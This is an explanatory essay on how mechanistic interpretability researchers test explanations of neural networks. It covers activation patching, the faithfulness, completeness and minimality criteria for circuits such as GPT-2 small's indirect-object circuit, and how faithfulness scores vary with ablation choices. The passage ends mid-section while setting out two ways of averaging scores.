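# What counts as a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability

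## What is a mechanistic explanation, and how could one be wrong?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing its internal parts and how they interact. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of numerical operations. People design the operations and the training process, but training sets the numbers (the network's weights, or parameters) that determine what the network computes. When a language model answers "Rome" to a question about where the Colosseum is, it uses steps that no person wrote. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats what the network has learned as an algorithm, which researchers reverse engineer by breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and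 testing it. Testing is the contentious step, because a description of a network's insides can sound right and even predict the outputs but still be false.

Chris Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish this work from methods that highlight the pixels with the most influence on an image classifier. The meaning of "mechanistic" has since drifted. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four uses of the word. In the narrowest, research is mechanistic only if it finds causal mechanisms inside the network. A looser technical use covers any study of a network's internals, causal or not. The other two uses are cultural. One refers to work from a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject out of concern about AI risk, and the other to interpretability research in general. The label is therefore a poor guide to what a paper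 has shown. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stay close to the narrow use, asking that research both examine the internals and base its causal claims on interventions. The definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also requires an explanation to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could contradict it.

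### Inside a language model

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. Activations are the values the network computes along the way. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, describes the series of vectors at one token's position as the model's running state for that token.

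Each layer contains two kinds of machinery. Attention heads carry information between positions, with the restriction that a position can receive information from itself and from earlier tokens but never from later ones. Each head computes attention weights, which set how much every available position contributes. A block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Its units are neurons: each one adds up its inputs in fixed proportions and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. Both kinds of machinery add their results to the running state:

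state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

This sum lets researchers isolate what one component contributed and remove or replace it. (A "component" is any unit that an explanation refers to, from a single neuron to a whole layer.) After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It outputs one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

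Single neurons often make poor units of explanation because many respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they claim represent something, such as the colour blue. Researchers disagree on the exact definition. Barez and colleagues require a feature to both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect the model's behaviour. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for finding features, is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

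A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, produces a behaviour. "Behaviour" here means only a task, a set of inputs and a score.

### Ablation and activation patching

A capable model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The simplest way to find out whether a component matters to this answer is ablation, which means replacing the component's activation with a reference value and seeing what changes. The reference value can be zero or the component's average activation over many inputs. The average is a little less arbitrary because zero has no special meaning inside the network.

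Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations on this sentence carry several facts at once: the sentence is in English, it concerns the Colosseum, and it is about a location. Ablating a component that handles any of these facts may spoil the answer, and the researcher cannot tell from the spoiled answer which fact the component handled.

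Activation patching tests for information that differs between two sentences. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. She then runs it on a similar sentence, "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. She compares the logits for "Rome" and "Paris", often by subtracting one from the other (the logit difference). If the answer shifts towards Paris, the activation carried information about the landmark. She repeats the procedure for other layers and positions. Both sentences are in English and about a location, so the experiment doesn't test where the model represents those facts. If she had used "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead of the Louvre sentence, she would have been looking for where the model represents the language.

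The result also depends on which way she copies. Here the Colosseum run is the clean run and the Louvre run is the corrupted one. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, or "noising", tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer "Rome". Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, or "denoising", tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring "Rome" back. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. If component C gives the right answer only when A and B both send it the right signal, noising A alone breaks the answer, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two signals, denoising A restores the answer, but noising A does nothing because B still works. A researcher who only noises one component at a time would miss a redundant pair like this and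 might conclude that neither component is involved.

### Location, representation and algorithm

Suppose the researcher now publishes an explanation in which a middle-layer MLP retrieves the city at the position of the landmark's name, the activation there stands for "Rome", and an attention head copies it to the end of the sentence, where it becomes the answer. She needs separate evidence for each of her three claims: where the model computes the behaviour (location), what an internal state stands for (representation) and what steps the model carries out (algorithm).

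If she replaces the activation with the one from the Louvre sentence and still gets "Rome", that is evidence against the location claim, but it doesn't refute it. Researchers have found backup heads, which do little in a normal run but take over when another head is disrupted. Ablation can therefore make a component look less important than it is. Restoring an activation can have the opposite effect. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in an early layer copies "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring the later neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean activation already contains the results of everything upstream. Concluding that the model computes the answer in that neuron would leave out the head.

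Location claims are also limited by the prompts used to test them. Patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, each asking which country the person leads, finds components that distinguish the two. It misses components that represent facts true of both sentences, such as that the answer is a country or that the person is a political leader.

A claim that an internal state represents something can be wrong because the state does not track that thing. A neuron labelled "blue" that responds just as strongly to something unrelated has the wrong label, or at best an incomplete one. The claim can also be wrong because the model does not use the information, even though it is present. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property in the model's activations. A successful probe shows only that the property can be decoded from the activations.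 Testing whether later layers use it requires intervening on the model.

A state's apparent content can differ from its effect on the model's output. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer so that a researcher can read the state there as a ranking of tokens. At the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the ranking at layer 20 had "France" first and "Paris" third. Yet when they copied that state into "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model answered "Paris", so labelling the state by its top-ranked token would have been a mistake. Even a successful intervention does not show that the researcher has found the only representation of a concept. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can push a model towards or away from refusing requests by changing its activations along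 one direction, but the model may also encode refusal in other places and forms.

Algorithm claims are the most ambitious of the three and the easiest to get wrong without noticing. For example, a language model continues the sequence ABABA with B. A well-known explanation is that attention heads called induction heads work together to find an earlier A and pick out the token after it. But a much cruder rule, "repeat the token from two places back", also gives B. On the sequence ABCA, induction still gives B, but the cruder rule gives C. Tests on alternating sequences alone therefore can't show that the model is using induction.

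Better test inputs won't always reveal a wrong explanation, because two different algorithms can give the same output for every input. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. A person might do these sums by carrying, but the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. An explanation based on carrying could have predicted the network's answers and still been wrong about the steps, an error that only evidence from inside the network can expose.

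An explanation can also be true but incomplete. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some researchers call an explanation mechanistic only if it gives a complete causal path from input to output. An explanation based on induction heads doesn't meet that standard, because one would still have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern in ABABA and how it gets from the earlier B to the prediction. It seems to me that this makes the explanation incomplete but not false.

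### Convincing people and matching the model

Before circuits were widely studied, language researchers used a simpler kind of explanation, based on attention weights. Many of their models computed these weights over the input words, and researchers displayed them as a heat map and treated the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much deleting the word changes the prediction. Different weights should also lead to different predictions. In recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence, neither expectation held consistently.

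Jain and Wallace's best-known example is a negative film review. The network put heavy weight on the word "waste", which seems a plausible reason to call a review negative. They then constructed a different set of attention weights that highlighted "was" instead, left the rest of the network unchanged, and got nearly the same prediction. They argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible, and that the heat map was therefore misleading even though it looked sensible.

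Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with other importance measures but objected to how they swapped the attention weights. A network computes its attention weights with a component trained alongside all the others. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that component and chosen new weights separately for each review, without showing that any network would produce them. So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded on some tasks, though the weights could vary less than the earlier experiment had suggested. When they gave the alternative weights to a simpler model that looked at each word in isolation, it usually did much worse than with the original weights. They also found that on some tasks a network with equal weights for all words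 did about as well as one with learned attention, so those tasks can't help settle the dispute.

Their complaint about the swap applies well beyond attention. An ablated component also holds a value that the network might never have produced. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching with activations from real inputs, partly because it tends to keep the model closer to its normal operation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also had a conceptual objection: attention might offer one explanation among several, so finding another would prove little. They concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), the debate neither proved nor disproved that attention weights explain predictions.

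Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, turned this distinction into a rule for evaluating explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The worst combination is plausible but unfaithful, because a false explanation can do more harm when it is more convincing. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

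Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval cannot serve as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Practical success is no better as a test. They imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlight content words, and they would make better decisions, even though none of the maps had any link to the model's reasoning.

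Faithfulness proved harder to define than unfaithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness relied on unstated assumptions, including that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is a serious problem for mechanistic work, which looks inside networks because those with identical outputs may compute them differently. A method that correctly gave different explanations of two such networks would fail a test based on this assumption.

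They also thought the field had fallen into an unproductive routine of finding a counterexample to each method and declaring the method unfaithful. Because an explanation simplifies the model, it will differ from the model on some input. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

Researchers who study circuits developed a graded measure of something narrower, which they call faithfulness. It usually means how closely a circuit, run on its own, reproduces the full model's score on a behaviour, and it is one of three criteria, along with completeness and minimality. A circuit could match the model's score through different steps. Mechanistic faithfulness is the stronger requirement that the explanation follow the same internal steps as the model.

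## What do faithfulness, completeness and minimality require of a circuit?

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed the three criteria to check its own account of how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong answer is "John", the subject. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had explained a larger piece of a language model's natural behaviour from input to output. GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still try out new methods on this task, and later papers define the criteria by reference to the 2022 paper.

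### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and answering with the one left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do roughly this.

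Their search used a second set of sentences, built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and there is no right answer. To ablate a head, they replaced its activation with its average over these sentences. This average preserves the grammar of the template but not the information about which name appeared twice. An average over the original sentences would still have carried the information that a name was repeated, because a name repeats in every one of them.

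They also introduced path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a head, so it can't show whether the head affects the answer directly or through other heads. To do path patching, the researcher picks a head and a receiver, which may be the model's final state or the input to another head. She runs the model on the original sentence, but gives the chosen head its output from the three-name sentence and holds every other head at its original value. She records the value the receiver would get, then runs the original sentence again, replacing only the receiver's value with the recorded one. If the logit difference drops, the route from the head to the receiver matters.

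Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in the late layers raised the logit difference directly. At the end of the sentence these heads attend mainly to the indirect object and copy it, so Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. Four earlier heads influence where the name movers attend, and those four depend on still earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has seven classes:

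| Class | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the subject's name to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that the subject's name has appeared before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
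| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The evidence is better for some classes of head than for others. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They tested the S-inhibition heads by patching in activations from sentences with different names or a different word order. These heads carried both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and the position mattered more. For the duplicate token and induction heads, they skipped several checks for lack of time.

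Wang and colleagues also kept all of the model's MLPs when they ran the circuit "on its own", so they were running 26 heads together with MLPs whose part in the task they did not explain. When they ablated every MLP after the first, the average logit difference fell to −1.1, which means that the model now tended to prefer the wrong name.

### Backup heads

To check whether they had overlooked any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they had found, all at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They picked the eight with the largest direct effect after the ablation and added them to the circuit as backup name movers.

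Only four of the eight behave much like the originals. Two copy both names about equally, one favours the subject, and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues don't know why the model has such heads. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network and so favours networks that still work without them.

Backup heads make it hard to decide what belongs in an explanation. They contribute little on an ordinary run, and a circuit without them can match the model's score. But someone who relied on that smaller circuit would wrongly expect the model to fail when its name mover heads are removed.

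### The three definitions

Wang and colleagues write M for the model, C for the circuit and F for the score, which in their case is the average logit difference. F(C) is the score after ablating every head outside the circuit. C∖K is the circuit after ablating a further set of components, K. The criteria are then:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K ⊆ C.
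- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is some K ⊆ C∖{v} for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

A complete circuit keeps matching the model when the researcher damages both in the same way. In a minimal circuit, every component makes a difference in at least one damaged version of the circuit.

Suppose a model has three parts, A, B and D. It scores 1 if A, B or both are intact, and 0 if both are ablated. D has no effect. The circuit {A} is faithful because it scores 1, the same as the full model. It is not complete, because removing K = {A} from both leaves the circuit empty with a score of 0, while the model still has B and scores 1.

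The circuit {A, B} passes all three tests. If the researcher ablates only A or only B in both the circuit and the model, each still scores 1. If she ablates A and B together, the circuit and the model each score 0. The circuit is minimal even though removing A from the intact circuit changes nothing, because the definition lets her ablate B first, and removing A then lowers the score from 1 to 0. The circuit {A, B, D} is faithful and complete but not minimal, because removing D never changes the score, whichever other components are ablated.

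With three parts, one can check every K by hand, but a circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and each requires two scores averaged over many sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built by a greedy search that added one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible.

A single bad K refutes completeness, but a sample without one doesn't establish it, because the researcher may have missed one. Minimality is much easier to pass because the researcher needs only one favourable K for each component and is free to search for it.

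### How the circuit scored

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues compared the circuit's score with the model's. The circuit came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, recovering 87% of the score. They set no threshold for how small this gap must be, but they also tested a naive circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads, two of the induction heads and one of the duplicate token heads. The naive circuit has half as many heads but came within 0.1 of the model, so it is more faithful by this measure.

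The easier completeness tests reversed the ranking. After removing random sets or whole classes of heads, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model, while the naive circuit did much worse than the model. However, the greedy search found sets for which the 26-head circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, most of the model's original score. The naive circuit had similarly large mismatches, so the extra heads gave no clear advantage on the hardest test.

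The greedy search also gave few clues about what was missing. One of its sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, which together don't correspond to any recognisable function. Wang and colleagues reported the failure and left it to future work.

Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was very low. A head only had to change the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. For one backup head, Wang and colleagues first ablated all the name movers and negative heads, which left a score of 0.45. Removing the backup head then lowered the score to 0.41, so it is hard to call that head an important part of the mechanism. The formula also ignores the direction of the change. With two name movers already ablated, removing the third raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11, and the test counted this increase as a reason to include the head.

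Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model identifies the subject by detecting a repeated name, then repeating the indirect object should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition. It is weaker evidence for the 26-head circuit because, as Wang and colleagues concede, someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

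### Counterexamples to the definitions

The greedy search showed that this circuit fell short of the criteria. Niels and Iván examined whether the criteria themselves measure what they are supposed to, and built toy models in which the formulas give strange results. They published this work in a post on the forum LessWrong, written during the winter 2023–24 round of ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a research training programme.

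In one example, component A performs the task perfectly. Of two other components, one always outputs −1 and the other always outputs +1, and the model adds all three outputs. The constants cancel, so the model scores 1 with both or with neither. With only one of them, the sum is wrong and the score is 0.

The whole model, {A, −1, +1}, passes all three tests. It counts as minimal because removing either constant makes the answer wrong. But {A} also passes all three and is the better explanation. The minimality test doesn't detect that the constants are unnecessary because it measures the effect of removing a single component, and these two can only be removed together. Niels and Iván conclude that the test should cover every group of components.

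The circuit {A, +1} is incomplete by the formula, even though removing a part would make it complete. In ordinary language, an incomplete thing lacks something. This happens because the formula includes faithfulness as a special case. If K is empty, completeness requires F(C) to be close to F(M), so any circuit whose score is far from the model's is incomplete, whether it has too few parts or too many. Niels and Iván would prefer criteria that measure separate things.

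They also object that the completeness test only removes components, so it can't show whether adding one would improve the circuit. This seems too strong, because in the A, B and D example the test does show that {A} is missing something. It doesn't show what is missing, which was also the problem with the greedy search on GPT-2 small.

Whether the whole model counts as minimal can depend on how finely the researcher divides it. If she treats the two constants as a single component, removing it changes nothing, so the model is not minimal. If she treats them as two components, the model is minimal. The finer division hides unnecessary parts here, although one would expect it to expose more of them.

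Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, deal with groups of components by distinguishing four grades of minimality. All four start from a circuit that is faithful by whatever standard the researcher has chosen:

- In a quasi-minimal circuit, there is at least one component whose removal breaks faithfulness.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component breaks it.
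- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of components breaks it.
- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest faithful circuit in the model.

Their example is a network that receives two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₂. It combines its components by XOR, an operation that gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. One component outputs x₂, and two others both output x₁. These three form a locally minimal circuit, but the two copies of x₁ cancel, so both can be removed and the remaining component still outputs x₂. Even subset-minimality doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit. A component that outputs x₁ and one that outputs x₁ XOR x₂ together give x₂, and neither can be removed, but a single component that outputs x₂ is enough on its own.

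Backup heads pose a different problem. The formula works as its designers intended, but one may still object to its requirement that a circuit contain every backup head to be complete. Niels and Iván call this a design decision that people could defend or attack. Whether backup heads belong in the circuit probably depends on what the explanation is for. An account of how GPT-2 small normally finds the indirect object could reasonably leave out heads that do little in a normal run, but someone who wants to disable a behaviour by ablating the responsible heads needs to include them.

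### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by hand. Most later researchers use automated searches, which test or estimate the importance of every connection in the model and keep the important ones. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why these searches tend to miss redundant parts.

They treat a component that receives signals from several others as a gate. An AND gate responds only if all the signals arrive, an OR gate responds if at least one does, and in an ADDER gate each signal adds its own share. Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit had already shown that noising (corrupting part of a clean run) and denoising (restoring part of a corrupted run) can disagree about the first two. Chen and colleagues built all three gates into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads and ran three kinds of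 automated search on it:

| Gate | Output with both heads | Output with one head | Output with neither | Heads found by noising | Heads found by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Both | One or none |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | One or none | Both |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | Both | Both |

When two heads form an OR gate, a search that uses noising may find one of them or neither, depending on how it works. A greedy search corrupts the first head and discards it permanently because the output doesn't change. When it then corrupts the second head, the output collapses, so it keeps that one. If it had started with the second head, it would have kept the first. Methods that learn which connections to keep also end up with one of the two, depending on their random starting values. Faster methods estimate the importance of each connection while all the others are intact, so they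 find neither.

Since most automated searches use noising, they recover AND and ADDER gates but tend to lose parts of OR gates. In any search that rewards faithfulness and small size, keeping a second input to an OR gate does not improve the score. Chen and colleagues address this by combining the effects of noising and denoising, which also lets them sort the connections. Those found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. The sorting works only if the two searches return circuits of about the same size. Otherwise, some ADDER connections are misclassified.

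The experiments used GPT-2 small on three tasks, including indirect object identification. Removing a circuit found by the combined method damaged the model's performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone. The combined method also found more consistent circuits across 30 runs with different random seeds, as we would expect if ordinary searches choose arbitrarily between interchangeable parts.

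The gates largely fit the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. The inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while those to an AND gate usually came from different classes. For example, induction heads needed signals from both duplicate token and previous token heads.

The combined circuits were about as faithful overall as the ordinary ones, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage. They also state without proof that any circuit breaks down into the three gates. None of these gates lets one component suppress another, so they don't account for the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, and they don't fit the XOR network either. Chen and colleagues further assume that each gate connects directly to the output, which affects what they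 mean by completeness.

### Later meanings of "completeness" and "minimality"

For Wang and colleagues, a complete circuit "contains all the nodes used to perform the task". Chen and colleagues measure completeness by removing the circuit from the model and seeing how badly the model then does. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) uses a similar test. So do Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, who normalise the result:

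completeness = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Here F(∅) is the score with everything ablated. The formula gives the share of the model's performance that survives without the circuit, so a low number is good, though the everyday meaning of "completeness" could suggest the opposite. "A perfect circuit thus has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0", they write. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an 11-neuron circuit with a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2, so the model keeps a fifth of its original probability for the right answer when the circuit is removed. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) adds another sense of completeness, in which a circuit must also work on prompts that were not used to select it.

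The removal test is popular because it takes only one measurement, whereas the 2022 definition requires a search through subsets, and Chen and colleagues point out that a small sample of subsets may give an unreliable answer. But the removal test is much weaker, because it covers only the case in the 2022 definition where K is the whole circuit. Setting K to the empty set gives the faithfulness test, so researchers who report only these two numbers have not checked any of the subsets in between.

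A circuit can be faithful and pass the removal test yet still omit a backup component. Suppose a behaviour requires P and also requires either Q or R. The circuit {P, Q} is faithful, and it passes the removal test because the model can't do the task without P, but it omits R, the backup for Q. The 2022 test would detect the omission with K = {Q}, because the circuit fails without Q while the full model still works using R. Chen and colleagues found that the best score on the removal test requires every input to every OR gate, but their result doesn't cover this case because the OR gate here reaches the output only through an AND gate.

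The naive circuit for indirect object identification would probably pass the removal test even though it contains no backup name mover heads. Removing the circuit removes all four S-inhibition heads, which leaves the backup heads with little information for choosing between the names.

Some researchers acknowledge that they have not established completeness. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, studied small subsets of a model's parameters that predict the next token from the current token alone. They note that a complete circuit in the 2022 sense is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Because checking completeness is often intractable, they suggest testing necessity and sufficiency instead. They add that their subnetworks may not be complete, since other parameters could perform the same function. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, define completeness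 in words but leave it out of their method, citing the amount of computation existing tests require.

The meaning of "minimality" has changed less noticeably. In 2022 it meant that a circuit has no irrelevant components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses it to mean that the circuit is "as sparse as possible while remaining faithful". Mondorf and colleagues also look for the smallest circuit, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that some authors call the property sparsity. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) still tests each component, but it removes the component from the otherwise intact circuit, rather than letting the researcher ablate a set K first, and requires performance to drop by a specified amount.

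These newer definitions give the opposite result for redundant parts. The circuit {A, B} from the earlier example is minimal by the 2022 definition, because A matters once B is removed. It is not minimal by the newer definitions, because either part alone is enough, and it fails even the weakest of Hadad and colleagues' four grades. The circuits that pass are {A} and {B}, and neither is complete. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) suggests that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, while a circuit that is also complete should be relatively unique. If a model has backups, a researcher who looks for the smallest faithful circuit will leave some of them out, and which ones may depend only on the order of the search.

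## How much does a faithfulness score depend on how it is measured?

The 87% faithfulness score that Wang and colleagues reported for their indirect object circuit depends on what they replaced the removed heads with, where in the sentence they removed them, and how they averaged the results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies of transformers and found that no two used the same procedure.

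### The choices behind a score

Testing a circuit's faithfulness requires choosing values to replace the activations outside it. Besides zeros and averages, researchers use "resampled" activations, each taken from a single other input. Some instead add random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens and use the resulting activations.

Replacing activations with zeros also removes information that is the same for every prompt, such as the fact that every sentence in the indirect object task calls for a name. Averages and activations resampled from similar sentences preserve this information. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest zeros for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and averages for those who take that mechanism as given and want to know how the model selects the right name.

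Replacing activations with averages also gives different results from replacing them with resampled activations. Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, has to say whether a player's sport is football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced activations throughout the model with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. With resampled activations it was never right, because the replacements always came from a prompt about a player of a different sport. In both tests a circuit has to work without help from the rest of the model, but with resampling it also has to overcome evidence for a wrong answer.

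The other choices affect what a good score would support:

| Choice | Option | What the researcher is testing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit removed | Whole components | Whether these components are enough, however they are connected |
| | Single connections | Whether these particular connections are enough |
| Position | The whole sequence | Whether the components are enough if they can work at every token |
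| | Specified tokens only | Whether they are enough at the places where the explanation says they work |
| Direction | Normal input, everything outside the circuit corrupted | Whether the circuit can maintain the behaviour |
| | Corrupted input, circuit restored | Whether the circuit can bring the behaviour back |

The last option, restoring the circuit's components during a corrupted run, can also let the restored signal travel along connections outside the circuit. Corrupting everything outside the circuit blocks those connections.

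A researcher also has to choose what to measure at the output. The logit difference compares two tokens and leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. The proportion of correct answers doesn't show how narrowly the model got each answer right or wrong. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, covers every token, including many that have nothing to do with the task.

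Any measure based on the correct answer can also reward a circuit for departing from the model when the model is wrong. If GPT-2 wrongly answers "John" and the circuit correctly answers "Mary", the circuit gets credit even though it failed to reproduce what the model did. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by comparing the circuit's choice with the model's choice from a fixed set of candidates. This seems clearly better if the aim is to explain the model, since its errors need explaining too.

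### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues rescored three published circuits using different procedures, concentrating on the circuit for indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues had described that circuit in terms of connections between heads, but tested its faithfulness by removing whole heads. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they removed connections instead. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically significant only when they removed whole heads. Scores were also consistently lower when they ignored the token positions specified for the circuit.

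The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed removes connections and keeps to the specified positions. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is awkward for the original result, because a score of 87% suggests that the circuit is missing only a little of the mechanism. A score far above 100% suggests that it is missing something that weakens the model's preference for the right name.

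Smaller details also affected the score. Wang and colleagues calculated their averages from about seven sentences per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more sentences. The circuit also did better on sentences that mention the subject first ("John and Mary went to the store, John…") than on those that mention it second.

The second circuit came from a four-layer model that fills in parameter names in the documentation of Python functions. When Miller and colleagues removed connections, the circuit scored much better with average activations than with resampled ones. It scored low when they kept its components only at the specified positions, which suggests that some of the computation happens at other positions in the text. The third circuit, for the athletes task, also scored much worse with resampling. This is consistent with what the researchers who found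 it had claimed, because they were looking for where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have the full circuit.

Knowing a model's algorithm does not necessarily settle which faithfulness score is right. Miller and colleagues tested this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Their example model outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input of a given length. Zeroing the connection destroys that information and breaks the program, while resampling leaves it intact because the replacement carries the same positions. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit when tested by zeroing but not when tested by resampling.

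The difference had misled earlier researchers. They had tested three automated search methods against the circuit required under zero ablation, even though the methods used or approximated resampling, and none fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and tested all three against the circuit required under resampling, which they recovered perfectly.

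Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines a best circuit only once the researcher also specifies the ablation and the output measure. The explanation being tested can justify some of these choices. The test should remove connections if the explanation is stated in terms of connections, and it should distinguish between token positions if the explanation specifies them. But no similar rule settles whether "find the positions" was part of the Tracr model's task.

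The procedure used to measure faithfulness may affect which circuit scores higher, and so which one a researcher chooses. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size from the same automated search. It judges them by how they behave on prompts not used in the search, mostly by how often they give the intact model's answer. In some comparisons, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score. Changing the intervention used for scoring changed how often this happened and how much worse the higher-scoring circuit was.

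### Averaging before or after division

Most researchers report faithfulness as a fraction of the model's score, and there are two ways to calculate it over a set of prompts. Write m(C) and m(M) for the logit differences of the circuit and the model on one prompt. The researcher can average first and then divide, as Wang and colleagues did, or divide on each prompt and then average:

ratio of averages = average of m(C) / average of m(M)

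average of ratios = average of [m(C) / m(M)]

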